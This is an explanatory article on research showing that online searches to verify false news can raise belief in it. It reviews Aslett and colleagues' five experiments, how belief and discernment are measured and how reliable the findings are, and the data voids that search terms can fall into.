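# When searching to verify a claim increases belief in false claims

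## Checking a claim by searching, and how its effect on belief is measured

A verification search is an online search to find out whether a claim or article is true. Teachers, social media companies and governments have recommended such searches for years as a defence against false news. But research published since 2023 has found that, under some conditions, people who search before judging a false story become more likely to believe it.

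In 2021, an article's headline warned that the United States faced an "engineered famine" and tied the danger to COVID-19 lockdowns and vaccine mandates. Professional fact-checkers judged the article false or misleading. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, recorded what people typed into Google when they checked this article and which pages it returned. Most searches that contained "engineered famine" brought up at least one unreliable site, while searches for "famine" without "engineered" brought up none. Reliable outlets had little reason to use the full phrase, so a reader who copies it from the headline may find the same claim on what looks like a separate source and take that as confirmation.

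### Why the advice looked safe

In April 2017 Facebook showed users in 14 countries an alert that linked to tips for spotting false news, as Fortune (2017) reported. One tip was to look at other reports. Facebook's *How People Help Fight False News* (2018) explains that a story may be false if no other news source carries it, and is more likely to be true if several sources the reader trusts carry it. The U.S. Surgeon General's *Health Misinformation* page advised people to type a health claim into a search engine and see whether a credible source had verified it. Schools also teach this kind of checking. The Digital Inquiry Group, formerly the Stanford History Education Group, writes free lessons on judging online information, including *Intro to What Do Other Sources Say?*, which introduces students to checking claims against other sources.

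Many people say they check claims by searching. When the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, asked people in its 2025 survey where they would check news they suspected was false, 38% named news outlets they trust, 35% official sources and 33% search engines. In an Australian survey reported by the broadcaster SBS, 88% of people had tried to verify something they saw in the news or on social media, most often through a search engine. Unlike a trusted newspaper or a government website, a search engine only leads people to sources. Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, who co-wrote the Reuters Institute's report, said on its podcast that this raises the question of which sources they will find.

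The advice to search first assumes that reliable pages about the claim exist and will turn up, and that pages which agree reached their conclusions separately. Young Scot's *How to Fact Check*, a guide for young people, makes the second assumption when it suggests that finding the same information on several sites shows that other reporters have come to the same conclusion. That is often right, but Aslett and colleagues point out that low-quality news sites reuse each other's stories, that most false stories are never fact-checked, and that the checks which do appear may come days or weeks late. In the meantime, a search can land in a data void, a term or question for which few or no reliable pages exist, and the results may agree only because the sites copied each other.

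Hardly anyone had tested the advice to check claims by searching before Aslett and colleagues did so in five experiments, published in *Nature* in December 2023. They note that QAnon, a conspiracy movement, urged people to "do the research" themselves, which is some reason to doubt that research reliably corrects false beliefs.

### The five steps of a check

It helps to break a check into steps, since a search can go wrong at one of them while the others go well.

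1. The claim. The reader settles what needs checking. The famine headline contains at least two candidates: that hunger is coming, and that somebody arranged it. Evidence for the first (a report of rising food prices, say) is easy to mistake for evidence of the second.
2. The query. The reader turns the claim into search words, either by copying the headline or by describing the matter in other terms.
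3. The results. The search engine returns pages in a certain order, and most of what the reader could learn depends on what is near the top.
4. The reading. The reader decides which results to open, how closely to read them and how far to trust each one.
5. The judgement. The reader concludes that the claim is true, concludes that it is false, or gives up undecided.

One good way to handle the reading step is what media literacy teachers call lateral reading, which means judging a page by leaving it and looking up what other sources say about it and its claim. Digital Inquiry Group's *Teaching Lateral Reading* contrasts this with vertical reading, in which the reader stays on the page and judges it by its contents, including what the site's owners say about themselves. The group arrived at the method by watching professional fact-checkers work. A verification search can be part of lateral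 reading, but the two are not the same. Someone who pastes a headline into Google and skims another page with the same headline has left the original page without learning who publishes either one. Aslett and colleagues call the spread of lateral reading lessons an interesting step that deserves further testing.

Whether the reader or the tool carries out the middle steps depends on the tool. An ordinary search engine handles only the results. Google's *Automatically generating and ranking results* describes a ranking process that weighs the meaning of the query, each page's relevance, quality and usability, and the searcher's location and settings. The most basic sign of relevance is that a page contains the same keywords as the query, and one sign of quality is that other prominent websites link to it. For current news, fresh pages count for more. These signals are reasonable stand-ins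 for usefulness, but none of them tests whether the claim in the query is true. MediaSmarts, a Canadian media literacy organisation, tells readers to go past the first page of results and not to treat their order as a guide to reliability. Google partly allows for the problem with notices, described in its guide to ranking systems, that appear when those systems have low confidence in the overall quality of the results.

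An AI summary is a machine-written answer placed above the links on a results page, such as Google's AI Overview. A Google engineer explained in an interview covered by Search Engine Journal that Google's software can split a complex question into several searches, run them in parallel and combine the results into a single text. The links are still listed underneath, but the reader first sees a summary of sources they have not read.

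Google does not show these summaries for every search. According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), it disables them for certain news queries, particularly breaking stories, and displays a row of news reports instead. A search about a false story may therefore return no summary within hours of its publication but return one a month later. The product also keeps changing, so test results from one year's version may not hold for the next. In October 2026 Google announced clearer links and more context about sources in its AI answers (Budaraju, 2026, *More ways to connect with the web from Search*), and in November it published a document on how it selects those links (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*).

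A web-searching chatbot goes further, using a language model to send queries to a search tool, read the pages returned and write one answer, usually with links. The user asks the question and decides whether to believe the answer, but the software does nearly everything in between and often suggests a verdict too. The user can also dispute the answer or ask for more. The Reuters Institute found that about 10% of people use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and that a third of those users ask a chatbot how reliable a news source is.

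### Putting a number on belief

Aslett and colleagues asked participants to assess the central claim of an article, with three possible answers: true, misleading or false, and could not determine. The simplest measure of belief is the share of people who choose "true". For each article, the researchers took the most common verdict from a panel of professional fact-checkers as the correct answer.

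This measure is easy to understand but coarse, because it combines "false" and "could not determine". A person who moves from undecided to "true" counts the same as one who moves from "false" to "true", and a move from "false" to undecided is not counted, though it is also a step in the wrong direction. For this reason, the researchers also asked for a rating from 1 (definitely not true) to 7 (definitely true), and in one experiment added a four-point accuracy scale. The measures mostly agree. People who answered "true" rated the article about 2.75 points higher on the seven-point scale than people who did not. The measures can still disagree when an effect is small, since a slight change in belief can lead people to answer "true" while barely changing the average rating.

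The search effect is how much asking people to search first changes the share who rate a claim as true. It can be expressed in percentage points or as a relative change, and the two figures can differ a lot. If 30% of people believe a false story without searching and 36% believe it after searching, the effect is 6 percentage points, or a 20% increase. Nieman Lab's *Asking people to “do the research” on fake news stories* (2024) reported the result of the first *Nature* experiment as a 19% increase, which is 5.7 percentage points.

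Even if searching increases belief in false stories, it does not necessarily make people worse at telling true from false. That ability, called discernment, is measured as the share of true claims rated true minus the share of false claims rated true. Suppose two similar groups each judge one true story and one false story, and only one group searches first. The difference between the groups' scores estimates how searching affects discernment.

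| | No search | Search first | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate the false story true | 30% | 36% | +6 points |
| Rate the true story true | 50% | 65% | +15 points |
| Discernment | 20 points | 29 points | +9 points |

Searching misled some people about the false story, but the group that searched still told the two stories apart better than the group that did not. If belief in the true story had risen by only 2 points, to 52%, discernment would have fallen from 20 points to 16, even with the same effect on the false story. A study that tests only false claims therefore cannot show whether searching helps or hurts overall. In the first *Nature* experiment, belief rose by 5.7 points for false articles and 7.2 points for true ones, a difference smaller than the margin of error on either figure.

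Discernment gives true and false claims equal weight, but people may not check them equally often. With the numbers in the table, searching produces 15 extra correct verdicts for every 100 checks of a true story and 6 extra mistakes for every 100 checks of a false one. If a fraction *f* of the stories people check are false, the net gain per 100 checks is 15(1 − *f*) − 6*f*, or 15 − 21*f*, which is positive when *f* is below five sevenths, about 71%. Searching therefore improves overall accuracy for someone who looks up everything in an ordinary mix of news, most of it true. It may well reduce accuracy for someone who looks up only wild stories, most of them false, even though the table shows better discernment. Aslett and colleagues likewise say that the practical meaning of their results depends on how often people search about true news and how often about false.

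Researchers usually measure the quality of the pages a search returns with the source-quality score from the company NewsGuard, which rates a news site's reliability from 0 to 100. NewsGuard's journalists and editors assess sites against nine criteria of credibility and transparency. They have rated more than 5,000 news sites, which account for about 95% of the news that people consume in the United States and four large European countries. The main experiments count a site below 60 as unreliable. Each article gets its site's score, even if it is a true report on a disreputable site or a mistaken one in a respected newspaper.

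### What random assignment adds

A survey can show who searches and what they believe, but it has trouble showing whether searching changed the belief. If people who look up false stories believe them more often than people who don't, the search may have misled them, or they may have searched because they already found the stories half plausible. Surveys also rely on self-reports, and the Reuters Institute's *How the public checks information it thinks might be wrong* warns that many people may overestimate how often and how thoroughly they check things.

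In a randomised comparison, researchers choose at random which participants to ask to search. The two groups are then alike on average, both in traits the researchers measured, such as age, education and politics, and in traits they did not, such as a taste for alarming stories. If both groups judge the same articles over the same period, and the group asked to search believes the false ones more often than the other group does, by more than chance would explain, the request caused the difference.

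Strictly, this design measures the effect of asking people to search. Some people who are asked will ignore the request or make little effort, and some in the other group will search anyway. Both tend to make the measured gap smaller than the effect of searching itself. Aslett and colleagues suspect this is why they found their largest effect in the one experiment where software let them verify that people had searched.

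Random assignment supports a causal conclusion only about the groups it created. Aslett and colleagues also found that people in the comparison group who searched without being prompted were more likely to believe false stories. That finding is closer to everyday life, where people choose what to look up, but it has the same weakness as a survey because nobody assigned those people to search. Splitting the searchers by the quality of the pages they saw has a similar problem. People got better or worse pages partly because of the words they typed, and people who paste in a headline may differ in other ways from people who rephrase it. The researchers say that this part of their analysis does not establish cause. To isolate the effect of the results, an experimenter has to choose the pages and decide at random who sees which.

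## Five experiments in which searching raised belief in false news

An experiment on how searching affects belief in new false stories has to run while the stories are new. Earlier researchers had mostly chosen or written the articles themselves, and had often tested them months after people stopped reading them. On each day of a study, Aslett and colleagues instead took the most popular article of the previous 24 hours from each of five groups of sites: liberal mainstream, conservative mainstream, liberal low-quality, conservative low-quality, and low-quality with no clear political leaning.

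The two mainstream streams each drew on ten of the 100 news sites that Americans read most. The low-quality streams came from a list of unreliable sites that earlier researchers had compiled. For mainstream articles, the team measured popularity with CrowdTangle, a tool that tracked links on Facebook pages. Facebook had banned the pages of most of the low-quality sites, so for those the team used the sites' own feeds. The team selected articles by a fixed rule, so nobody could pick false stories that suited the hypothesis.

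Six professional fact-checkers from national news organisations, none of them employed by a site in the study, were paid $10 for each article they rated. Most articles got five ratings, and the most common verdict became the article's label. For the last two studies, the team hired six other fact-checkers to rate each article a day ahead, so that participants could see the verdict as soon as they finished. The pandemic had begun by then, and the team did not want participants to leave misinformed about it.

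Participants read each article on the site that had published it, within 48 hours of publication in the first two studies and within 72 hours in the last two. The third study deliberately used old articles. Before searching, participants in the search group were told to find the best available evidence about the article's central claim from someone other than the article's author, using a search engine or the website of a source they trusted. If they found no trusted source, they were to look for the most relevant evidence from any source, "even one you don't trust". They then entered their search words and pasted in a link to the best evidence they had found.

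That last instruction is a little odd, because a reader who finds nothing from a trusted outlet might reasonably take that as a warning, which is roughly what Facebook's tips recommend. The researchers instead nudged people to keep looking until they found something, which could have inflated the effect. They ran another experiment without some of the instructions and found similar effects, so the wording is probably not the main cause.

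### Searchers against non-searchers

The first study ran on ten days between 21 November 2019 and 7 January 2020, with 3,006 Americans recruited through the survey company Qualtrics. Each person judged three of that day's five articles, and the researchers randomly chose who would be asked to search. Thirteen articles were labelled false or misleading, and the two groups gave these a total of 2,275 ratings.

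Asking people to search made them 5.7 percentage points more likely to rate a false article true. If the request made no difference, a gap at least this large would still turn up about four times in a hundred (p = 0.037). The average rating on the seven-point scale rose by 0.16, but this was not statistically significant (p = 0.154).

The 19% increase in the *Nature* paper is the same 5.7-point change in relative terms. Dividing 5.7 by 0.19 therefore gives the share of participants who believed a popular false story before searching, about 30%. The same division gives about 32%, 37% and 34% for the next three studies.

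Aslett and colleagues summarize the increase in belief in false news as about 20 percent, a fair relative figure for the first four studies. The five effects range from 0.12 to 0.21 standard deviations, which researchers usually call small.

### The same people, before and after

In the second study, which built on the first, people in the comparison group rated their third article as usual, then received the search instructions and rated it again. The team recruited 4,252 people over about a month of survey days, ending in February 2020. Just over 1,000 of them rated one of 33 false articles twice.

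After searching, people were 7.1 percentage points more likely to give a "true" rating than before (p < 0.0001), a relative rise of 22%. Ratings on the seven-point scale rose by 0.24. The researchers consider this a harder test than the first study because people like to be consistent, and here changing their rating meant overruling an answer they had just given.

Everybody answered twice, so the team could also see who changed their minds. Of the people who had correctly called the article false, 17.6% switched to "true" after searching. Of those who had wrongly called it true, only 5.8% switched to "false". More of the people who were undecided at first went on to answer "true" than "false". The two percentages refer to different groups, so subtracting one from the other does not give the 7.1 points. Nieman Lab listed the 17.6% alongside the increases from the other studies, but the comparable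 figure for study 2 is the 22%.

Nobody in this study rated an article twice without searching in between, and the researchers' point about consistency does not make up for that. A second reading may make a claim feel more familiar and so more plausible, and people who have just spent several minutes finding evidence may feel they owe the researchers a firmer answer. Either would look like an effect of searching. One result suggests that rereading is not the full explanation. If rereading made all articles seem truer, it should also have raised belief in accurate articles from mainstream outlets, but belief in those fell by 2.4 points on the second rating (p = 0.069). However, most people already believed those articles, so belief had less room to rise.

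Study 3 repeated study 2 with new people and the same 33 false articles, three to five months after publication. The team hoped that fact-checks and ordinary reporting would have supplied the missing information by then. They recruited 4,042 people between 16 March and 28 April 2020, about 1,000 of whom rated a false article before and after searching. Belief rose by 6.6 points (p = 0.0018), or 18%, only slightly less than when the articles were new. Better pages may have appeared that people did not find or did not take in, or nobody may have written corrections for many of these stories. The researchers did not record the search results in this study, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

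### A pandemic, then a browser plug-in

Popular false stories are often about subjects that reliable outlets ignore, but study 4 used only articles about COVID-19, which was heavily covered. It ran on eight days between 28 May and 22 June 2020. The sample was small, with 1,130 recruits, of whom 386 rated one of 13 false articles twice. Belief rose by 6.7 points (p = 0.045), a relative increase of 20%, and the seven-point rating rose by 0.26 (p = 0.0054). Heavy coverage of a subject evidently did not protect people from a false claim about it, though a p-value so close to the usual cut-off of 0.05, from only 13 articles, is weak evidence by itself.

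The fifth study went back to comparing two groups. It ran on 12 days between 13 July and 9 November 2021, with 1,677 participants from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay. Everyone installed a browser plug-in. In the search group, it recorded the Google results each person saw, and people had to search with Google to receive full payment. In the other group, it recorded only browsing history.

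This study, with 17 false articles and 1,485 ratings, had the largest effect of the five, a rise of 10.7 points (p = 0.0143). The rise was significant on a four-point accuracy scale (p = 0.043) but not on a seven-point one (p = 0.201). It appeared only among people whose search results included unreliable sites or were of below-average quality, not among those whose results came only from very reliable sites.

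### Searching also raised belief in true articles

Before the first study, the researchers also registered a prediction that searching would raise belief in true articles. It did in studies 1, 3 and 5, by 7.2, 4.7 and 15 points (p ≤ 0.0001 each time). The rises of 2.1 and 3 points in studies 2 and 4 were not statistically significant.

The change in discernment is the change for true articles minus the change for false ones. The *Nature* paper does not report this calculation.

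| Study | Comparison | False articles rated true | True articles rated true | Change in discernment | Rough margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two groups, fresh articles | +5.7 | +7.2 | +1.5 | ±6.5 |
| 2 | Same people, fresh articles | +7.1 | +2.1 | −5.0 | ±4.3 |
| 3 | Same people, months later | +6.6 | +4.7 | −1.9 | ±4.8 |
| 4 | Same people, COVID-19 articles | +6.7 | +3.0 | −3.7 | ±7.8 |
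| 5 | Two groups, logged searches | +10.7 | +15.0 | +4.3 | ±11.4 |

All figures are in percentage points. The discernment column is calculated from the published point estimates. The margins are rougher, because they are derived from the p-values and treat the true-article and false-article estimates as independent. Where a p-value is reported only as "below 0.0001", the margin is an upper limit.

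In four of the five studies, the change in discernment is well within the margin of error, so it is unclear whether searching made people better or worse at telling true from false. In Study 2, discernment fell by 5 points, which is probably a real decline. Discernment rose slightly in the two studies that randomly assigned people to search or not, and fell in the three that asked the same people twice.

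Searching increased belief in false articles in all five experiments. But studies 1 and 5 do not support the stronger claim that searching leaves people more confused about the news, because people who searched in those studies became more likely to call nearly everything true.

The average for true articles hides a large split, which the researchers explored by dividing the true articles according to where they appeared.

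| Study | True articles, mainstream outlets | True articles, low-quality outlets | Low-quality outlets: true minus false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4.5 | +10.5 | +4.8 |
| 2 | −2.4 | +8.1 | +1.0 |
| 3 | no change | +11.5 | +4.9 |
| 4 | no change | +8.5 | +1.8 |
| 5 | +9.1 | +23.0 | +12.3 |

Searching raised belief in true stories from low-quality sites far more than in true stories from established ones. The researchers offer two explanations. First, most readers already believe stories from familiar outlets. Without any search, between 65% and 80% of ratings of true mainstream articles were "true", which left little room for an increase. Second, readers have no such reason to trust a story from an unfamiliar site, so finding the same story elsewhere raises their belief a lot.

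The last column, also a calculation, compares true articles from low-quality sites with the false articles. The comparison is sensible because nearly all the false articles came from similar sites. *Do Your Own Research*, the preprint version of the paper by Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, reports that all but two came from low-quality sources. Discernment rose in all five studies, though by only one point in study 2. The falls in the first table therefore come from mainstream articles that people mostly believed anyway. The second table better fits someone who searches only when a story from an unfamiliar site looks doubtful. For that person, searching may help on balance even while it makes some false stories more convincing. The split was exploratory and the team did not test discernment in it, so this result is little more than a reason to run such a test.

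The measure also doesn't show whether the new believers would otherwise have called the article false or been undecided. *Testing the Effect of Information on Discerning the Veracity of News* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports another two-group comparison, with articles chosen by the same routine. Searching raised "true" ratings by 7.1 points for true articles and 5.9 points for false ones. It did not change the share of people who correctly called a false article false, so on balance the extra believers must have been people who would otherwise have answered "could not determine". This is less harmful than leading people to abandon a correct judgement, although study 2 shows that searching does that too. The comparison should not count as independent confirmation of study 1, because the same team ran it and the estimates are so close.

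### Were the false articles really false?

The most serious doubt is about the labels, because the professional fact-checkers often disagreed with one another. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement, was only 0.42. The researchers concede that this is quite low but note that it is slightly higher than in comparable work. In study 1 the fact-checkers were unanimous on a little over 45% of articles.

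The team checked how much this mattered by keeping only the false articles whose label would stay the same if one fact-checker changed their mind. The effect was in the same direction, but on the true-or-false question it was no longer statistically significant in two of the four studies checked, and on the seven-point scale in one of the four. Some of this loss of significance is due to having less data. Searching also had a weaker effect on the articles that fact-checkers most agreed were false.

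*How Search Engines Boost Misinformation*, in Scientific American, reports an objection from Joel Breakstone, who directed the Stanford group behind many of the lateral reading lessons. He suggested that some of the findings may come from confusing articles rather than from search results. He is right that the effect is concentrated in ambiguous cases. But confusion alone cannot explain the gap in studies 1 and 5, because both groups read the same confusing articles and only one of them searched. The objection does limit the kind of story the result applies to, so looking up a blatant hoax is probably safer than looking up a half-true story with a misleading slant.

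Wrong labels could also matter in a second way. If some of the "false" articles were actually true, searching would have turned up real support for them and raised belief for good reasons. If a share *q* of the false labels in study 1 were wrong, and searching raised belief in those articles by 10.5 points, as it did for other true articles from low-quality sites, the effect on the genuinely false articles would be (5.7 − 10.5*q*) / (1 − *q*). With one label in five wrong, the effect falls from 5.7 points to 4.5. It reaches zero only when about 54% of the labels are wrong. For the other four studies, the share needed ranges from 47% to 88%. Errors on that scale are hard to believe, even from a panel that disagreed as much as this one did, though errors large enough to reduce the effect by a point or so are quite believable.

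### Few articles, and many people who dropped out

Thousands of people took part, but they rated few false stories: 13 in study 1, the same 33 in studies 2 and 3, 13 in study 4 and 17 in study 5. These were at most 76 different articles, all popular in the United States between late 2019 and late 2021. With 13 articles, one or two unusual ones can move the average a good deal. The researchers allowed for this by comparing only people who had rated the same article, and by treating ratings of the same article as related when calculating uncertainty. The second correction tends to understate the uncertainty when there are few articles, so the p-values of 0.037 and 0.045 in studies 1 and 4 are weaker evidence than they appear. The agreement between studies is stronger evidence than any single p-value, even though study 3 reused study 2's articles and studies 1 and 2 probably shared some participants.

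People in the search group were also more likely to drop out. In study 1, among those who got past the consent questions, 51% of the comparison group and 58% of the search group failed to finish. In study 5 the gap was wider, at 20% and 62%. The researchers attribute this to the plug-in, which switched off if people in the search group did not stay on a results page for at least five seconds. They found no meaningful differences between the people left in the two groups in characteristics such as age, education and politics.

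That is only partly reassuring, because losing three in five people from one group can still unbalance the groups on traits that nobody measured. Those who put up with an awkward plug-in may have been more diligent than those who gave up, or keener on the money. The researchers attribute the large effect in study 5 to the checks on whether people had searched, but a changed mix of people could also explain it. That possibility is a reason to treat the 5.7 to 7.1 points from the other studies as a better guide to the size of the effect.

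The logged search results are also incomplete. The team has them for roughly three quarters of the ratings of false articles in the search group (73% by one count in the paper, 78% by another). The people whose results the plug-in captured were more liberal than the rest, by about 0.8 on a seven-point scale, and more digitally literate. The researchers used everyone who finished the survey to estimate the 10.7-point effect, so the missing results don't change it. But the findings about good and bad search results come from a somewhat more skilled group.

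### Changes to the plan

The researchers filed a plan for study 1 in advance and then departed from it twice. They added the adjustments for individual articles described above, and they replaced each person's political ideology with a measure of whether that ideology matched the article's slant, which they thought more likely to affect belief. The model they originally planned supports their hypothesis more strongly than the one they published, so they do not seem to have made the changes to get a favorable result.

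The team listed study 2 in the registered plan as an exploratory question with no prediction, and filed no plan for studies 3, 4 and 5. Still, they selected articles by the registered procedure in every study, and always reported first the outcome named in the original plan.

### People who were told to search

Danaë Metaxa, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Scientific American that the experiments do not capture how people naturally evaluate news, because not all participants could decide whether to search. People might behave differently if they could choose. Someone who looks up a story by choice has some reason to doubt it or some interest in the subject, and may know better what to type.

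Aslett and colleagues accept the limitation but reply that their design tests the advice itself, by estimating what would happen if people followed it. They also cite people in the comparison group who searched without being asked, though that evidence is only correlational. They similarly defend choosing the articles for participants, arguing that people on social media increasingly see viral stories they did not look for. Showing everyone popular articles therefore resembles at least an important part of how people come across news.

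The researchers' answer works better for the simple advice to "search" than for media literacy teaching. They say that courses such as Civic Online Reasoning, a set of school lessons, teach more than that. Nobody in these experiments had learned how to choose search words or find out who runs a website. The participants had a page of instructions, so the findings do not carry over to pupils who have had several weeks of lessons.

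### Search engines change

The studies ended in November 2021, before search engines began putting AI summaries above their links. The researchers warn that new ranking methods or search habits could change the result. A Google spokesperson told Scientific American that the company designs its ranking to favour quality and warns users when results on a fast-moving topic may be unreliable, and that several assessments found it better than other search engines at filtering out misinformation. The spokesperson also acknowledged that data voids remain a problem for every search provider.

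Some evidence suggests that search results for a given false story improve over the years. In *Query Smarter, Trust Better?*, Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues (2025) returned to the 17 false articles from study 5 more than two years after publication. They ran search queries written by a language model on Bing and kept only pages dated no later than the original article. Even so, the average source-quality score of the first results was around 94 to 95 out of 100, significantly higher than in the original logs. They think that publishers had taken down many false articles, and that search engines had ranked others lower. Nine of the 17 were no longer online. The comparison is loose because the search engine was different and the queries were machine-written, and results that improve two years later don't help someone who reads a story the day it appears.

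### What later researchers have added

No one appears to have published a direct replication with new false stories and a group assigned not to search. The closest study is in the same paper by Elsweiler and colleagues, who recruited 200 Americans to judge one misleading article each. The team picked four articles that were one to three days old and had professional fact-checkers confirm that they were misleading. After searching, 59.2% of participants correctly identified the article as fake, 31.3% believed it and 9.5% could not tell.

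Everybody in that study searched, so there is no way to know how many would have believed the articles without searching. The 31.3% is close to the starting levels in the first four *Nature* studies, but that doesn't show that searching did no harm, because the studies used different articles and some stories are harder to believe than others.

Elsweiler and colleagues also reanalysed the queries from study 5 and concluded that searching is not in itself the problem, and that how people search matters more than whether they do. The second claim is well worth pursuing, because in the logs, people who rejected a false article had typed different words, and more queries, than people who believed it. But the reanalysis covers only people who searched, so it can show that some searches go better than others without showing that the average search does no damage. Aslett and colleagues tested the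 average effect in a randomised experiment.

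## Data voids and the words people type

The term "data void" comes from Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing. In 2016 he and the researcher danah boyd noticed manipulators trying to capture search terms that hardly anyone else used. In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids*, boyd compares this to new brands picking an unusual name so that anyone who searches for it lands on their website. The manipulators, however, put up many pages around a term, so that a curious person who looked it up would find many sources that agreed.

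Golebiewski and boyd (2018), in *Data Voids*, define a data void as a search term for which the relevant pages are few, missing or "deeply problematic". One of their examples is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of about 500 people. Bing and Google reported tens of thousands of results for it, but the first page consisted mostly of entries that weather, property and directory sites generate automatically for every American town. Those entries are harmless, but so few pages mention the place that anyone could write a new one, tune it a little to rank higher, and get it onto the first page. Fewer than 3% of Bing queries lead to a second page, so the first page is all that most searchers see.

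A search engine can only rank the pages that exist. When a search term has no good pages, a bad page can reach the top without having to outrank any. According to boyd, search engines at the time never told people there was too little information, because their designers had built them to return something. Chatbots that search the web can run into the same gaps, which are the subject of *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026).

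### Five kinds of void

The 2018 report listed three types of void, and Golebiewski and boyd (2019) extended the list to five: breaking news, strategic new terms, outdated terms, fragmented concepts and problematic queries.

Breaking news opens a data void because people start searching before reporters know what happened. In November 2017 a gunman opened fire in a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas, a town that almost nobody had searched for before. Within hours, people on Twitter and Reddit were linking the town, and then the gunman's name, to the left-wing movement Antifa. Their claim reached the first page of results and the suggestions in the search box. A Newsweek headline attributed the claim to far-right media, but search engines cut the headline short, so people read on the results page that Antifa was responsible.

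News coverage eventually fills this kind of void, though not always in time. *Filling the Data Void* (EC, Copeland and colleagues, 2020) compared the timing of Google searches with the timing of news stories. After Sutherland Springs, the Washington Post and FactCheck.org corrected the Antifa rumour hours or days after most people had stopped searching, although the San Antonio Express and a few blogs were quicker. When a rumour spread in February 2020 that the Iowa Democratic caucuses were rigged, several large outlets published corrections during or slightly before the peak in searches.

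Strategic new terms are phrases that manipulators create web pages about before pushing them into the news. A "crisis actor" was originally someone who played a victim in an emergency drill. After the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School, conspiracy theorists used the phrase for real survivors and parents, whom they accused of staging the event. Searches for the phrase stayed low for years, then soared in 2018 after conspiracy theorists accused David Hogg, a survivor of the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, of being a crisis actor and CNN interviewed him about it. By then major outlets were debunking the claim, so a person who looked up the phrase that week would almost certainly have found accurate pages. But the same coverage had prompted people to search for it, and EC and colleagues could not say whether the coverage did more good than harm.

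A term becomes outdated when writers abandon it before searchers do. EC and colleagues give "social justice warriors" as an example. boyd (2019), in *Agnotology and Epistemological Fragmentation*, imagines a student who hears "social justice" in class and looks it up on YouTube. The first result is a video from PragerU, a conservative organisation, that presents the idea as manufactured. boyd thinks part of the trouble is that universities and archives want people to visit their own websites and rarely make videos explaining their material, while their opponents do.

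Fragmented concepts split one subject into separate sets of pages. People who search for "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" want to know about the same events, but their wording leads them to different sources. Problematic queries are questions such as "did the Holocaust happen?" Few people who know the history would phrase it that way, so historians may not think to write a page answering it. Golebiewski and boyd argue that the results for such questions stay bad until someone writes pages that answer them.

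The types of data void overlap, and "engineered famine", the phrase from the headline that Aslett and colleagues examined, does not fit neatly into any of them. It looks like a strategic new term, but the researchers did not show that anyone chose it to trap searchers. A writer who only wanted a striking headline could have created the same void by accident.

Golebiewski and boyd built their account from cases, which show that voids can mislead people but not how often. *How to Detect Information Voids Using Longitudinal Data from Social Media* (Scalco, Gesualdo and colleagues, 2026) provides some broader evidence from the rollout of COVID-19 vaccines in six European countries. It defines a void as a period when little reliable information on a topic is available, rather than as a search term. Misinformation made up a larger share of what circulated during these periods. This is a correlation,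 and it concerns what was online rather than what people came to believe.

### People sent to search

People may come across a data void by chance or because someone told them what to search for. Dylann Roof, who murdered nine Black churchgoers in Charleston in 2015, wrote that he had typed "black on white crime" into Google after reading about the killing of Trayvon Martin, and that the first site he found belonged to the Council of Conservative Citizens, a white supremacist group. His account of his own motives is weak evidence that the search changed him. The evidence for the void is stronger, because Golebiewski and boyd looked at the results and explain that almost nobody outside white supremacist circles made web pages using the phrase. After the murders, journalists wrote about the phrase and the results became more varied. White nationalists then moved on to another phrase.

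The sociologist Francesca Tripodi studied much more ordinary searchers. Columbia Journalism Review reported that she spent eight months in 2017 among Republican groups in two Virginia cities. Tripodi's *Searching for Alternative Facts* (2018) describes people who compared news stories with original documents, much as they compared sermons with the Bible. They went to Google for unbiased information because they thought it was neutral. One interviewee, whom Tripodi quotes in slides for NC State's *WiDS Responsible Machine Learning* (2021), read the first three to five articles, assuming they were the most clicked and the most read.

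Another interviewee, "Sarah", admitted that her searches rarely turned up other points of view. According to the passage that Nieman Lab reprinted, she took this as support for her claims, as if no other view existed. That inference is unreliable in a data void, where the absence of a rebuttal may only mean that nobody who could write one uses the searcher's words.

Tripodi also noticed that typing "Russia collusion" into Google brought up "delusion" as the first suggested next word, according to Benton Institute's *How ‘Googling it’ can send conservatives down secret rabbit holes*. The commentator Tucker Carlson had used the phrase "collusion delusion", and Tripodi said that nobody in the mainstream media had. Someone who had only begun to look up the subject could therefore pick one side's wording with a single click. Tripodi and Moeller write in *Data Voids and Echo Chambers* that people's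 worldviews influence which keywords they choose, and the keywords determine what they find.

Tripodi's fieldwork shows how careful people can strengthen a belief they already hold by searching. It cannot show how common this is, or whether Democrats do it less, because Tripodi studied only Republican groups.

### What the plug-in recorded

In Study 5, searching raised belief in false articles by more than in the other four studies. The study's browser plug-in saved the first ten Google results for each search. Among people checking a false article, 38% got at least one link to a site with a source-quality score below 60, compared with 15% of people checking a true article.

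So most people who checked a false story saw no site that NewsGuard rates as unreliable. But NewsGuard rates news sites, and Elsweiler and colleagues found that only about 30% of the pages in these results had a score. An unrated page could be a government website or an anonymous blog. Unreliable pages without a rating are not counted, so the 38% can only be too low.

Participants pasted in the article's exact headline or web address in about 9% of queries. For false articles, 77% of these queries returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other queries. A pasted headline can return the original article, which is itself on an unreliable site, so Aslett and colleagues removed the original from the results and counted again. The figures fell to 57% and 18%.

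These figures seem to support advising people not to paste headlines, a habit Aslett and colleagues call "lazy searching", but that advice could achieve little by itself. If 9 of every 100 queries about false articles are copied headlines, about 7 of those return an unreliable site, as do about 19 of the other 91. If the copied queries had returned unreliable sites at the same rate as the others, the total would have fallen from 26 to 21. Roughly three quarters of the queries that led to an unreliable site were not copied.

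The researchers counted a query as copied only if it contained the whole headline or the address, so they classed a query made of the headline's two most striking words as "different."

### One word in a headline

This happened with the famine article. Of the queries containing "engineered famine", 63% returned at least one unreliable site. Of all the queries about this article that returned an unreliable site, 83% contained that phrase. Plain "famine" queries returned no unreliable sites, so the remaining 17% must have used some other wording.

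Adding the word "engineered" to a search about the famine brought up a different set of sources. The word presupposes that somebody planned the famine, so the pages that match it come mostly from people who already think so.

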